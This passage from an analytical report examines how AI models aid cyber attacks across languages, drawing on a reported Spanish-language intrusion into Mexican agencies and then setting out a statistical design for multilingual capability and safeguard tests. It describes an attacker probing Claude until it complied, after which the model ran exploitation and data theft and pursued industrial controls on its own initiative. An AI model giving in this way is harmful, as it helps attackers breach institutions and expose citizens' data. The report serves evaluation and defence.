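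Language can also affect whether phishing gets past automatic defences. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models as filters in English, Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. All three caught at least as large a share of phishing emails in the other languages as in English, but they also flagged more legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English and 30.6% in Bangla, while GPT-4o went from 10.0% to 12.9%. A company couldn't use a filter that blocks almost a third of its legitimate mail, so it would have to make the filter less strict, which would probably let more phishing through. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones. Nine would be too few to show whether the models miss more attacks in some languages than in others.

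## The Spanish-language intrusion into Mexican government systems

An intrusion into Mexican government systems provides direct evidence of offensive cyber capability in a language other than English, although nobody designed it as a test. The attacker's conversations with the model were publicly accessible on the internet. They are much better evidence than counts of phishing emails, which can't show whether a model wrote the emails.

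Claims Journal reported in February 2026 that an unknown person had written prompts in Spanish telling Anthropic's Claude to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft of data. The activity began in December 2025. The findings come from Gambit Security, an Israeli company, which says the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records, civil registry files and government employees' credentials.

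Gambit sells security services and published the research on the day it announced its launch and $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic. But Anthropic confirmed part of the story. It investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. A representative said that the attacker had kept probing Claude until it complied, and that Claude still refused some later requests.

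Some of the alleged victims dispute the account. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. The attacker's logs are good evidence of what the model did, but they aren't enough to determine how much data left each agency.

The figure of 195 million can't be a count of living taxpayers, because Mexico has only about 130 million people. It may include companies, people who have died, and duplicates.

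### Where the accounts differ

Gambit followed its first publication with a technical report in April. News reports based on the two publications disagree about how long the operation lasted and how many organisations it reached. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, gives the highest number of organisations. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) describes a single attacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group.

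| Account | Duration | Organisations breached |
|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal | Roughly a month from December | Eight named |
| Paganini | About a month | 10 government agencies and a financial institution |
| Expert Insights | Late December to mid-February | At least nine |
| Live Science | Two and a half months | Nine |

Late December to mid-February is about seven weeks, so "two and a half months" is probably too long. The nine agencies and the longer period appear in accounts of the April report, which there was more time to prepare. But all four accounts rely on Gambit, so their agreement on other points isn't independent confirmation.

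Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* is more useful for that. The company was already tracking the same campaign when it found a server where the attacker had left conversations with the agent exposed. According to those conversations, the attacker compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. The shorter period may explain the lower count. Trend Micro also identified the operator as Spanish-speaking. Like Gambit, Trend Micro sells security products, and it may have read the same logs, so its report corroborates the contents of the logs better than the losses.

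### Where Spanish entered the operation

The attacker ran Claude as an agent. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Because each prompt produced about five commands on average, much of the work needed little Spanish.

The attacker passed data from the compromised servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which analysed it and wrote reports. The attacker then used these reports to give Claude its next tasks. A custom tool produced nearly 2,600 reports on more than 300 servers, according to Expert Insights. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, states that the GPT models wrote structured output in Spanish. Dragos helped Gambit examine the attack on Monterrey's water utility.

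The instructions and reports were therefore in Spanish, as was probably much of the material that the models read inside the agencies. None of the accounts gives an error rate for the reports, but if GPT-4.1 had regularly misread its input, the attacker would have had little reason to keep using it to choose targets.

The attacker also built a system that produced fake tax compliance certificates from live government data. The certificates had invalid digital signatures, but Expert Insights reports that they looked genuine to a person checking by eye. This required text and formatting that suited a Mexican institution, although the attacker could have copied both from a real certificate.

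Claude showed technical skill most clearly in the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly scripts that a model had written, and concluded that Claude did most of the technical work. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude recognised a system connected to the industrial controls and identified it as an important target. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems and no real knowledge of them. Claude tried to break into the system but failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the controls.

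Claude could evidently draw on relevant knowledge while working for a Spanish-speaking operator, including knowledge the operator hadn't asked for. But it is unclear whether Claude had learned this from English text. Dragos says the techniques were already well documented in public, and some of that documentation is in Spanish. A model that had learned a technique separately in both languages would look the same here as one that had transferred it from English.

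The attacker's tools also mixed languages. Claude gave the 17,000-line main script a name that included the words "APEX PREDATOR", and a backdoor that Trend Micro examined was called "implante_http", after the Spanish word for "implant".

The logs also contain evidence about Claude's willingness to help. Claude at first warned the attacker about apparent malicious intent, and at one point it objected that legitimate security testing doesn't involve hiding one's actions. Claims Journal quotes this objection in English without saying whether it is a translation. OpenAI says its models refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, which seems to conflict with Gambit's account of GPT-4.1 analysing stolen data. Both could be true if the models refused openly harmful requests but treated the analysis as ordinary data processing.

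### The missing comparison with English

The case shows that in late 2025 an attacker writing in Spanish could get useful help from commercial models against organisations that work in Spanish. An evaluator who assumed that models lose most of their attack skill outside English would have been wrong about Spanish.

The intrusion can't provide a transfer ratio because nobody ran the same operation in English. Claude might have needed only 900 prompts in English, or 1,200. Trend Micro also found that the operator interrupted and corrected the agent whenever it went off course. A misunderstanding would then add a prompt and a few minutes, and the final list of breached agencies might be the same in either language.

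It is equally unclear how much the models added to the attacker's own ability. Expert Insights reports that AI-assisted work produced about 75% of the commands run on remote systems, but a skilled person might have typed similar commands without help, only more slowly. The evidence about the attacker's skill is mixed. The attacker could tell when an agent was going wrong, but knew little about industrial controls and left the logs exposed.

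Spanish is also a high-resource language, and an attacker working in Telugu or Swahili might have had a very different experience.

Counting real cases in those languages wouldn't settle the question, because the count depends on how many people try and how many are discovered. Suppose 200 attackers use a model in Spanish and 20 use it in Swahili. In both languages, one in ten attackers succeeds, and researchers learn of one success in ten. On average, they would hear about two Spanish cases and 0.2 Swahili ones, even though the model is equally useful in both.

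Failed attempts are even harder to find. Trend Micro saw some fail against well-configured networks, but only because it was already following the people involved. Someone who gives up after a model misinterprets their first few prompts leaves no breach to investigate. Known cases also over-represent careless attackers, since researchers often find these cases through servers the attackers left exposed.

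### Other attackers in Latin America

Two other operations give some indication of the operator's language, although the evidence is weaker than a set of conversations:

| Targets | Likely language | Evidence for the language | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firms in Brazil | Portuguese | Text in scripts and programs | Agent and coder |
| Transport, ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador | Spanish | Words in web addresses | Coder |

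Trend Micro identified the Brazilian campaign in April 2026. Some of the attackers' scripts contained descriptions of reasoning and decisions, which suggests that an agent wrote them as it worked. The agent explored networks, looked for credentials and copied data. The scripts also contained Portuguese text, so the operator probably gave instructions in Portuguese. Trend Micro couldn't identify the model, so its performance can't be compared with Claude's in Spanish.

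The tactics were so similar to those in the Mexican case that Trend Micro at first suspected a connection. It now treats the groups as separate, mostly because of the difference in language. The tactics may be similar because models suggest the same standard methods in Spanish and Portuguese, or because the attackers learned them from the same public sources.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes what appears to be the same Brazilian group. It saw the attackers try nine versions of one tool within two hours, and considers the numbered versions and descriptive file names signs that a model wrote the code. This evidence is weaker than Trend Micro's, because people also number their files.

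In the operation in Mexico and Ecuador, the attackers hosted a chat interface for language models on their own server. Unit 42 infers that they used a model to write and repair scripts after their first attempts to collect data failed. Their web addresses included the Spanish words for "nickname" and "vaccines", but "vaccines" probably refers to a target, so it is weak evidence about the attackers. Unit 42 cites Gambit's report on the earlier activity, so the two cases may not be independent.

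None of these accounts describes a model used mainly for translation. The attackers seem to have shared a language with their targets and so to have needed little translation. The cases therefore don't show how much a model would help an attacker who knows no Spanish navigate a Mexican agency's files.

Two better-known cases don't help with this question either. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that hackers it suspected of working for the Chinese state had used Claude as an agent against 30 targets, with a few successes. In February 2026, Amazon described a small group that used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries. Claims Journal mentions both cases but doesn't give the language of the prompts. That language can't be reliably inferred from a hacker's suspected nationality, since Chinese-speaking hackers can write to a model in English.

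### Attack knowledge on non-English forums

Attackers also exchange methods and tools on forums, many of which aren't in English. *Lost in Translation* (Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) studied cybercrime forums in Arabic, German, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese to find out whether analysts who don't speak these languages could rely on machine translation. Its tests measure how well people and programs understand posts about attacks, which is only a loose proxy for the ability to carry out an attack.

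Attack material was plentiful in all five languages. The researchers collected 11,160 posts containing a link, file fingerprint or network address that security services recognised. About two thirds of these posts, including at least 785 in each language, contained something the services had flagged as malicious. The share among all forum posts would be much lower, because most posts contain none of these items.

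To compare translators, Mischinger and colleagues translated 400 posts in each language into English with GPT-4, Google Translate, a small Mistral model and DeepL, which didn't yet support Vietnamese. One native-speaking expert per language ranked the translations without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-4 came first most often in every language, from 43% of posts in German to 66% in Vietnamese. In Arabic it narrowly beat Google Translate, by 201 posts to 191.

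A ranking doesn't show whether the best translation was good enough. The experts thought the quality was generally high, but none of the systems handled slang consistently, and all of them struggled with badly written posts. The Mistral model sometimes cut text, added to it or changed code, and a missing character in code may matter far more to an attacker than a clumsy sentence.

Translation made almost no difference when programs sorted the posts. Mischinger and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on the original text and another on GPT-4's translations. These are the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

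| Task | Original language | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Type of crime, Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Type of crime, German | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Malicious links, files or addresses, all five languages | 0.89 | 0.88 |

People also reached similar conclusions from the translations and the originals. One researcher labelled 300 posts translated from Spanish and 300 from German, and agreed with native speakers who had read the originals on 89.6% of the Spanish posts and 96.3% of the German ones. Most of the German posts belonged to none of the crime categories, which makes high agreement easier. The disagreements were mostly about intent, such as whether someone asking for help with a tool was preparing a crime, and the original wording was often as ambiguous as the translation.

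Both tasks depend on the gist of a post. An attacker following a guide needs every step to be right, so these results probably overstate how much usable knowledge survives translation. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones should lose less. A foreign attacker could already use translations to judge roughly which Russian or Vietnamese posts were worth reading closely.

Mischinger and colleagues didn't check whether the forums contain techniques that are missing from English sources, or whether a model could use the forums' content. Their study therefore doesn't test the Frontier Model Forum's plausible concern that English-only tests overlook knowledge held in other languages. The collection also had no Chinese or Portuguese forums, so it doesn't show what the attackers in Brazil might have learned from others in their own language.

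## Designing capability evaluations that account for language

The Mexican intrusion shows that a model can help an attacker who writes in Spanish, but measuring how much more it would have helped in English requires a controlled test. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum described how developers are starting to design such tests for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

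### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

No developer can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing them into tiers:

| Tier | Languages | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of attackers, variety of scripts and language families, and available resources | Full capability tests |
| 2 | Additional languages | Basic capability tests |
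| 3 | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety check, plus some research |

The brief recommends wider language coverage for tests of safeguards, because an attacker can try any language, including one that few customers use. It doesn't assign particular languages to the tiers or suggest how many tasks each language needs.

For cyber attacks, the Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to measure uplift against a separate baseline for each language, showing what people could do in that language without the model. Its brief lists these baselines as future work, so few developers may have them yet. A fair baseline would also let people use an ordinary translation tool, because otherwise the measured uplift would include help that anyone can get for free.

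The brief also favours tasks written by native speakers, because translation introduces unnatural phrasing and shifts in meaning, and translated tasks miss harms that have no English equivalent. The writers need to know both security and the language, and few people know both well.

A model that saw the English version of a translated test and its solution during training may also recognise the task in Korean, and evaluators find such leaks harder to detect outside English. When memory helps more in English than in Korean, the leak also makes the capability gap between the two languages look larger than it is. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping test sets private and replacing them regularly.

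Evaluation tasks are harder to keep confidential when they are translated into several languages. A cyber task can contain details that would help an attacker, and every translator, translation service or annotation platform that handles it could leak them. An extra reviewer improves the translation but adds some risk of a leak. Export control laws may also restrict who can see a task, which makes review difficult if the only suitable reviewers live abroad.

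### The New Delhi commitments

At the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and India's Sarvam AI voluntarily committed to publish anonymised findings about how people use their models and to improve testing across languages and cultures. In *The Big Picture* (2026), The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched.

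The language commitment is mostly about how well models serve people. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) quotes its aim of giving people around the world "high-quality AI experiences" and notes that companies keep flexibility in choosing tools and methods. A company could probably meet the commitment with a benchmark of customer service in Hindi. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complaining that attendees discussed national security risks in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome.

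Critics doubt that voluntary testing will be good enough. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. They call for evaluators independent of the developers and want companies to publish detailed results.

Publishing the details of cyber tests could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that evaluators keep the tasks secret but publish aggregate results and a datasheet describing the threat, the baseline and any cultural assumptions. The datasheet should also include the languages, the number of tasks and the accuracy of any LLM judge, because readers can't interpret a gap in scores between languages without them.

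### Developers' cyber tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model does at least as well as Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card. To apply this finding to a Korean hospital, a reader would have to know the languages used in each test's instructions and environment.

Adding languages would be more useful in some tests than in others. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym, along with UK AISI's tests on cyber ranges. OSS-Fuzz and Firefox are real software projects, and translating a request to find flaws in their code would probably change little. CyScenarioBench is a better place to add languages because it includes simulated employees and internal wikis.

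Evaluators also have to decide whether they are testing a model or a product. If a chatbot helps an attacker in Hindi but not in English, the cause could be the model's training or the filters around it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the two separately so that developers know which to fix. Anthropic ran part of its agent testing for Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it uses in the product. In those tests, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result describes the model's willingness to help, not what a customer could get from the product. The design below measures ability, so it assumes evaluators can switch off the safeguards.

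### Choosing pairs of languages

A threat usually involves both the attacker's language and the target's, which may be the same. The operator in the Mexican case used Spanish against organisations that work in Spanish, while the gang behind many of the phishing emails sent to Japan speaks Chinese. A list of individual languages to test doesn't distinguish these cases. Evaluators should start with the attackers and targets they are worried about and use them to identify which language pairs to test.

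To test Korean properly, they would need five versions of a task like the museum exercise:

- everything in English
- a Korean instruction with English files, messages and people
- an English instruction with a Korean environment
- everything in Korean
- a Korean instruction that ordinary software translates into English before the agent reads it, with a Korean environment

The second and third versions separate the effect of the request's language from the effect of the language of the surroundings. The last version imitates a Korean speaker who uses translation software. The test includes it because translating the request first has closed about half of the language gap on research tasks. It differs from the third version because the software's English may contain mistakes that an English-speaking expert wouldn't make.

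In every version, the agent should be free to reason in any language, as it would be for a real attacker.

### Translating tasks without breaking them

*Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) attributes many faults in translated benchmarks to translating a question separately from its answers. The answers may then no longer fit the question's grammar, or the grammar may give the answer away. For example, the question could be which of three things is locked: the archive, the door or the safe. In Portuguese, "locked" must match the noun's gender, and only the word for "door" is feminine, so "trancada" reveals the answer. A translator who sees the question and answers together can reword the question to avoid this.

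Even widely used tests have had limited checking. Global-MMLU, which Anthropic used for its figures on general knowledge by language, was first translated with Google Translate, and people corrected only about 20% of the text, as Yukhymenko and colleagues point out.

Two methods aim to improve machine translation. In both, a language model writes several candidate translations. In the first, it then combines the best parts of each into a new version, which takes six model calls with five candidates. In the second, it ranks the candidates and corrects the winner. LLM judges tend to favour whatever they read first, so the ranking is repeated in a different order until each candidate has been in every position. With three candidates, the orders might be A-B-C, C-A-B and B-C-A. With five, the second method takes at least ten calls, five to translate and five to rank.

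Yukhymenko and colleagues report that their translations into eight European languages are better than existing ones. Part of their evidence comes from LLM judges, which may miss the same errors that the translator makes. Their software works with open models, so an institute could run it on its own computers without sending secret tasks to an outside service.

Even a well-translated task can be impossible to solve, but two checks would catch most of these cases. The first is to run a script containing a known solution on every language version. If it fails to capture the flag, a file may have been renamed or a program broken. The second is to have a security specialist who is a native speaker solve a sample of the tasks without seeing the English, which reveals unclear instructions and missing clues.

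Some tasks don't work in every language. For *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) translated 541 instruction-following prompts into French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba. At least two native speakers of each language compared the translations with the English and flagged instructions about capital letters, which Arabic and Hindi don't have. The researchers removed such prompts, leaving 371. A task in which museum staff want a passphrase "in lowercase and without accents" has the same problem in Korean, which has neither. An evaluator could instead ask for the lighthouse's name followed by the year it opened, and should make the same change in the English version.

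Ojewale and colleagues also translated 100 existing templates for maths problems and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Cyber evaluators could use templates too, with a program generating new lighthouses, dates and passphrases for each run. A model that had memorised an old answer would then gain nothing from it, though it might still remember the method.

### Separating translation damage from the language gap

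Native speakers can help in another way. Suppose security experts write half of the tasks in English and half in Korean, and translators then put every task into the other language. Bad translation now lowers the Korean score on half of the tasks and the English score on the rest. If g is the true language gap and t is the damage from translation, then

measured gap on tasks written in English = g + t

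measured gap on tasks written in Korean = g − t

The true gap is the average of the two measured gaps, and the effect of translation is half the difference between them. If the measured gaps are 11 points and 3 points, the true gap is 7 points and translation lowers scores by 4 points. This works only if translation lowers scores equally in both directions and the two task sets test similar skills. Tasks from Korea may depend more on local knowledge, so the experts should agree on the type and difficulty of the tasks before they write them.

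Tasks about local institutions, such as a tax office with its own file formats, may have no fair English counterpart. Evaluators should still include some because attackers will encounter such systems. They should report these scores separately and not use them to calculate a language gap.

### Prompts, budgets and grading

English usually has an advantage in elicitation because evaluators have spent months adjusting their English prompts and tools. A prompt translated directly from the final English version into Korean, for example, doesn't get that benefit. For each language, fluent speakers should have the same number of attempts to improve the prompt, using practice tasks that don't count towards the score. The test should also include several rewordings of the English prompt for comparison.

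Equal token budgets can put some languages at a disadvantage. UK AISI allowed models up to 2.5 million tokens on its easier capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks and up to 50 million on the harder ones. If the same work takes 1.5 times as many tokens in Korean, an agent with 50 million tokens can do only as much as one with about 33 million in English. Raising the Korean budget to 75 million would show whether the model is less capable in Korean, while keeping it at 50 million would show how much an attacker can do for the same price, assuming the developer charges by the token. Evaluators could run both tests, or raise the budget until scores stop improving in every language.

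A program should do the grading where possible, by checking for a flag or for a change in the target system. Phishing messages and written reports need a human or an LLM judge. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking LLM judges separately in each language and reporting how often human graders disagree. Evaluators can use the results of that check to correct the scores:

true success rate = (recorded rate − F) ÷ (H − F)

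H is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and F is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Suppose F is 5% in both languages, but H is 90% in English and 70% in Korean. Recorded success rates of 39% in English and 31% in Korean then both correspond to a true rate of 40%, so the whole 8-point gap comes from the judge's errors.

The correction makes the result noisier. For Korean, it divides by 0.65, which increases any random error in the recorded rate by about half. H and F are also only estimates, which adds more error. Grading more of the Korean transcripts by hand may be a better use of money.

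### A statistical model for the results

Because every task exists in each language, the simplest analysis is to compare each task with its own translation:

average gap = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

standard error = s ÷ √n

For each of the n tasks, d is the English success rate minus the Korean one, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. Pairing the results by task removes noise from some tasks being harder than others. It also stops evaluators from treating ten attempts at one task as ten different tasks.

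A mixed-effects model can analyse all five versions at once:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = μ + αI + βE + γIE + τT + u + vI + wE

- p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and can take any value, so the model never predicts a chance below 0 or above 100%.
- μ is the log-odds for a typical task with everything in English.
- I is 1 if the agent reads the instruction in Korean and 0 if it reads it in English. α is the effect of that change.
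- E is 1 if the environment is Korean and 0 if it is English, and β is the effect of that change.
- γ is any extra effect when both are Korean. It could be positive if agents find it easier to work in one language than to switch between two.
- T is 1 if software has translated the instruction into English, and τ is what that translation costs compared with an expert's English.
- u is how much easier or harder a particular task is than the typical one. v and w are how much the effects of the instruction and the environment differ on that task.

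The Greek letters have the same values for every task. The model treats u, v and w as random draws that average zero, and estimates how widely they vary. This lets evaluators generalise their results to similar tasks that weren't in the test.

With invented values of μ = 0, α = −0.1, β = −0.4, γ = −0.1 and τ = −0.05, a typical task gives these results:

| Instruction | Environment | Log-odds | Chance of success |
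|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0 | 50% |
| Korean | English | −0.1 | 48% |
| English | Korean | −0.4 | 40% |
| Korean | Korean | −0.6 | 35% |
| Korean, translated into English | Korean | −0.45 | 39% |

In this example, most of the loss comes from the environment, and a translator recovers much of what the Korean instruction costs.

Evaluators should convert log-odds estimates back into success rates before reporting them, because the same change in log-odds can produce very different gaps in success rate. A drop of 0.6 in log-odds lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points if the English rate is 50%, but by only 7 if it is 90%.

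Forty tasks may be too few to estimate every term reliably, especially γ, v and w, so an evaluator might have to leave some of those three out. The paired comparison is a useful check because it makes fewer assumptions. Neither method can correct for bad translations, which would show up in α or β as if the model lacked skill.

### Which score should decide

Risk decisions should use the highest success rate that evaluators find across the combinations of languages, translation and tools an attacker could choose, because attackers who get poor results in Korean can translate the request. In the example above, the three results for the Korean environment average 38%, but a capable attacker would write in English and succeed 40% of the time.

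Attackers have less control over the environment language. Somebody who wants to break into a particular Korean hospital has to deal with Korean files. Evaluators should therefore find the strongest route for each environment language:

risk in environment e = the highest success rate in e over all instruction languages and translation methods

In the example, the figure is 50% for English environments and 40% for Korean ones. A developer deciding whether to release a model worldwide should use 50%, since some attackers will pick an easier target. An agency that protects Korean hospitals would care more about the 40%.

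Testing languages other than English is more likely to change a developer's decision when that decision depends on uplift rather than raw success rates. English may nearly always have the highest success rate, although a model could do better in a language that has more material on a local system. English is less likely to show the greatest uplift. Suppose English-speaking novices succeed 20% of the time without a model and 50% with one, while Swahili-speaking novices go from 5% to 42%. English has the higher success rate, but the model adds 37 points in Swahili and only 30 in English, so a threshold based on uplift would depend on the Swahili result.

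With safeguards on, an attacker may also get the most help in a language in which the model refuses less often, so a product test should look for the highest rate of completed harmful tasks in any language.

A company that claims its model works well across languages should report both the average and the weakest score, because someone who needs help in Yoruba can't benefit from the model's ability in English. Most of the testing promised in New Delhi measures this quality of service. Risk decisions shouldn't use the average, because adding a language the model handles badly would make the model look safer.

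### The highest of twelve scores

Picking the highest score creates a statistical problem, because the highest score is often partly luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30% in all twelve languages of a test, and each measured rate has a standard error of 3 points. The largest of twelve independent, normally distributed errors is about 1.63 standard errors on average, so

expected top score = 30 + 1.63 × 3 ≈ 35%

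If the risk threshold is 35%, at least one language will exceed it about 44% of the time, even though none should. Adding languages makes a false alarm more likely.

Using the same tasks in every language reduces the bias, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all twelve scores together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess falls by half, to about 2.4 points. But the shared error remains, and it could push every language over the threshold at once.

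The most reliable fix is to retest the highest-scoring languages on new tasks and use only the new results. If evaluators retest every language that scored no more than two standard errors below the threshold (here, 29% or higher), they will miss a language with a true rate of 35% only about 2% of the time. But if the true rate is 30% in every language, seven or eight of the twelve will qualify for retesting. Using more tasks in the first round would reduce that number.

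A statistical model can also pull extreme scores towards the average. If the true rates differ between languages with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3, then 4² ÷ (4² + 3²), or 64%, of the variation in scores reflects real differences between languages. A language that scores 38% when the average is 30% then gets an estimate of about 35% (30 + 0.64 × 8). This takes less work than retesting, but it can make an exceptional language look ordinary, and twelve languages are barely enough to estimate how much the true rates differ, so retesting is worth the extra work when the risk is serious.

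Attackers might also try the same task in several languages, which can help even if no single language works better than English. To measure this, evaluators should compare one attempt in each of twelve languages with twelve attempts in English. If they used only one English attempt, they would mistake gains from retrying for gains from switching languages.

### Many languages or a few

Testing English and eleven other languages with the design above takes 45 versions of each task, one in English and four for each other language. That doesn't include pairs such as Chinese instructions with a Japanese environment. With 40 tasks and five attempts at each version, the number UK AISI makes at each of its harder CTF tasks, the test would need 9,000 runs. At a limit of 50 million tokens per run, it could use up to 450 billion tokens. Testing only English and Korean would need 1,000 runs.

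Even if computing is cheap, a limited translation budget forces a choice between covering more languages and testing more tasks in each. A team that can afford 480 good translations could put 40 tasks into each of twelve languages, or 160 tasks into each of three. If the effect of language varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of each language gap is at least 3.2 points with twelve languages and 1.6 with three. Testing three languages also requires fewer translators with access to secret material, and lets the team properly check the judge for each language.

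The argument for testing many languages is that nobody knows in advance which ones will give unexpected results. It is strongest for safeguard tests, because attackers need only one language in which the safeguards fail. These tests also take less work per language, since many of them consist of short requests with no files to translate.

Evaluators can't use general language tests to fill gaps in their cyber evaluations. Ojewale and colleagues measured the difference between each model's best and worst scores in English, French and Spanish. For Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B, the difference averaged 5.9 points on fixed question sets but was 25.9 points on instruction-following prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had differences of 3.0 points in reading comprehension and 31 in following instructions. In maths the pattern reversed, with a difference of 14.4 points on a fixed set and 8.6 on new versions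 of templated problems. These tests measure different skills and the models are small, so the exact figures matter less than how poorly the difference on one test predicts the difference on another.

For offensive capability, it seems better to test a few languages well than a dozen badly. A team could use the full design for English and two or three other languages, and translate only the instructions for the rest. That simpler check would miss most problems the model has reading files in the local language, but it could reveal a language in which the model unexpectedly does as well as in English or better.

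At least one of the fully tested languages should be low-resource. Spanish or Japanese may matter more to current threats, but the best models already do almost as well in them as in English on general knowledge. If a model can work through a folder of Swahili documents nearly as well as a folder of English ones, it is unlikely to do much worse in Spanish than in English. A good result in Spanish would be weaker evidence about Swahili.
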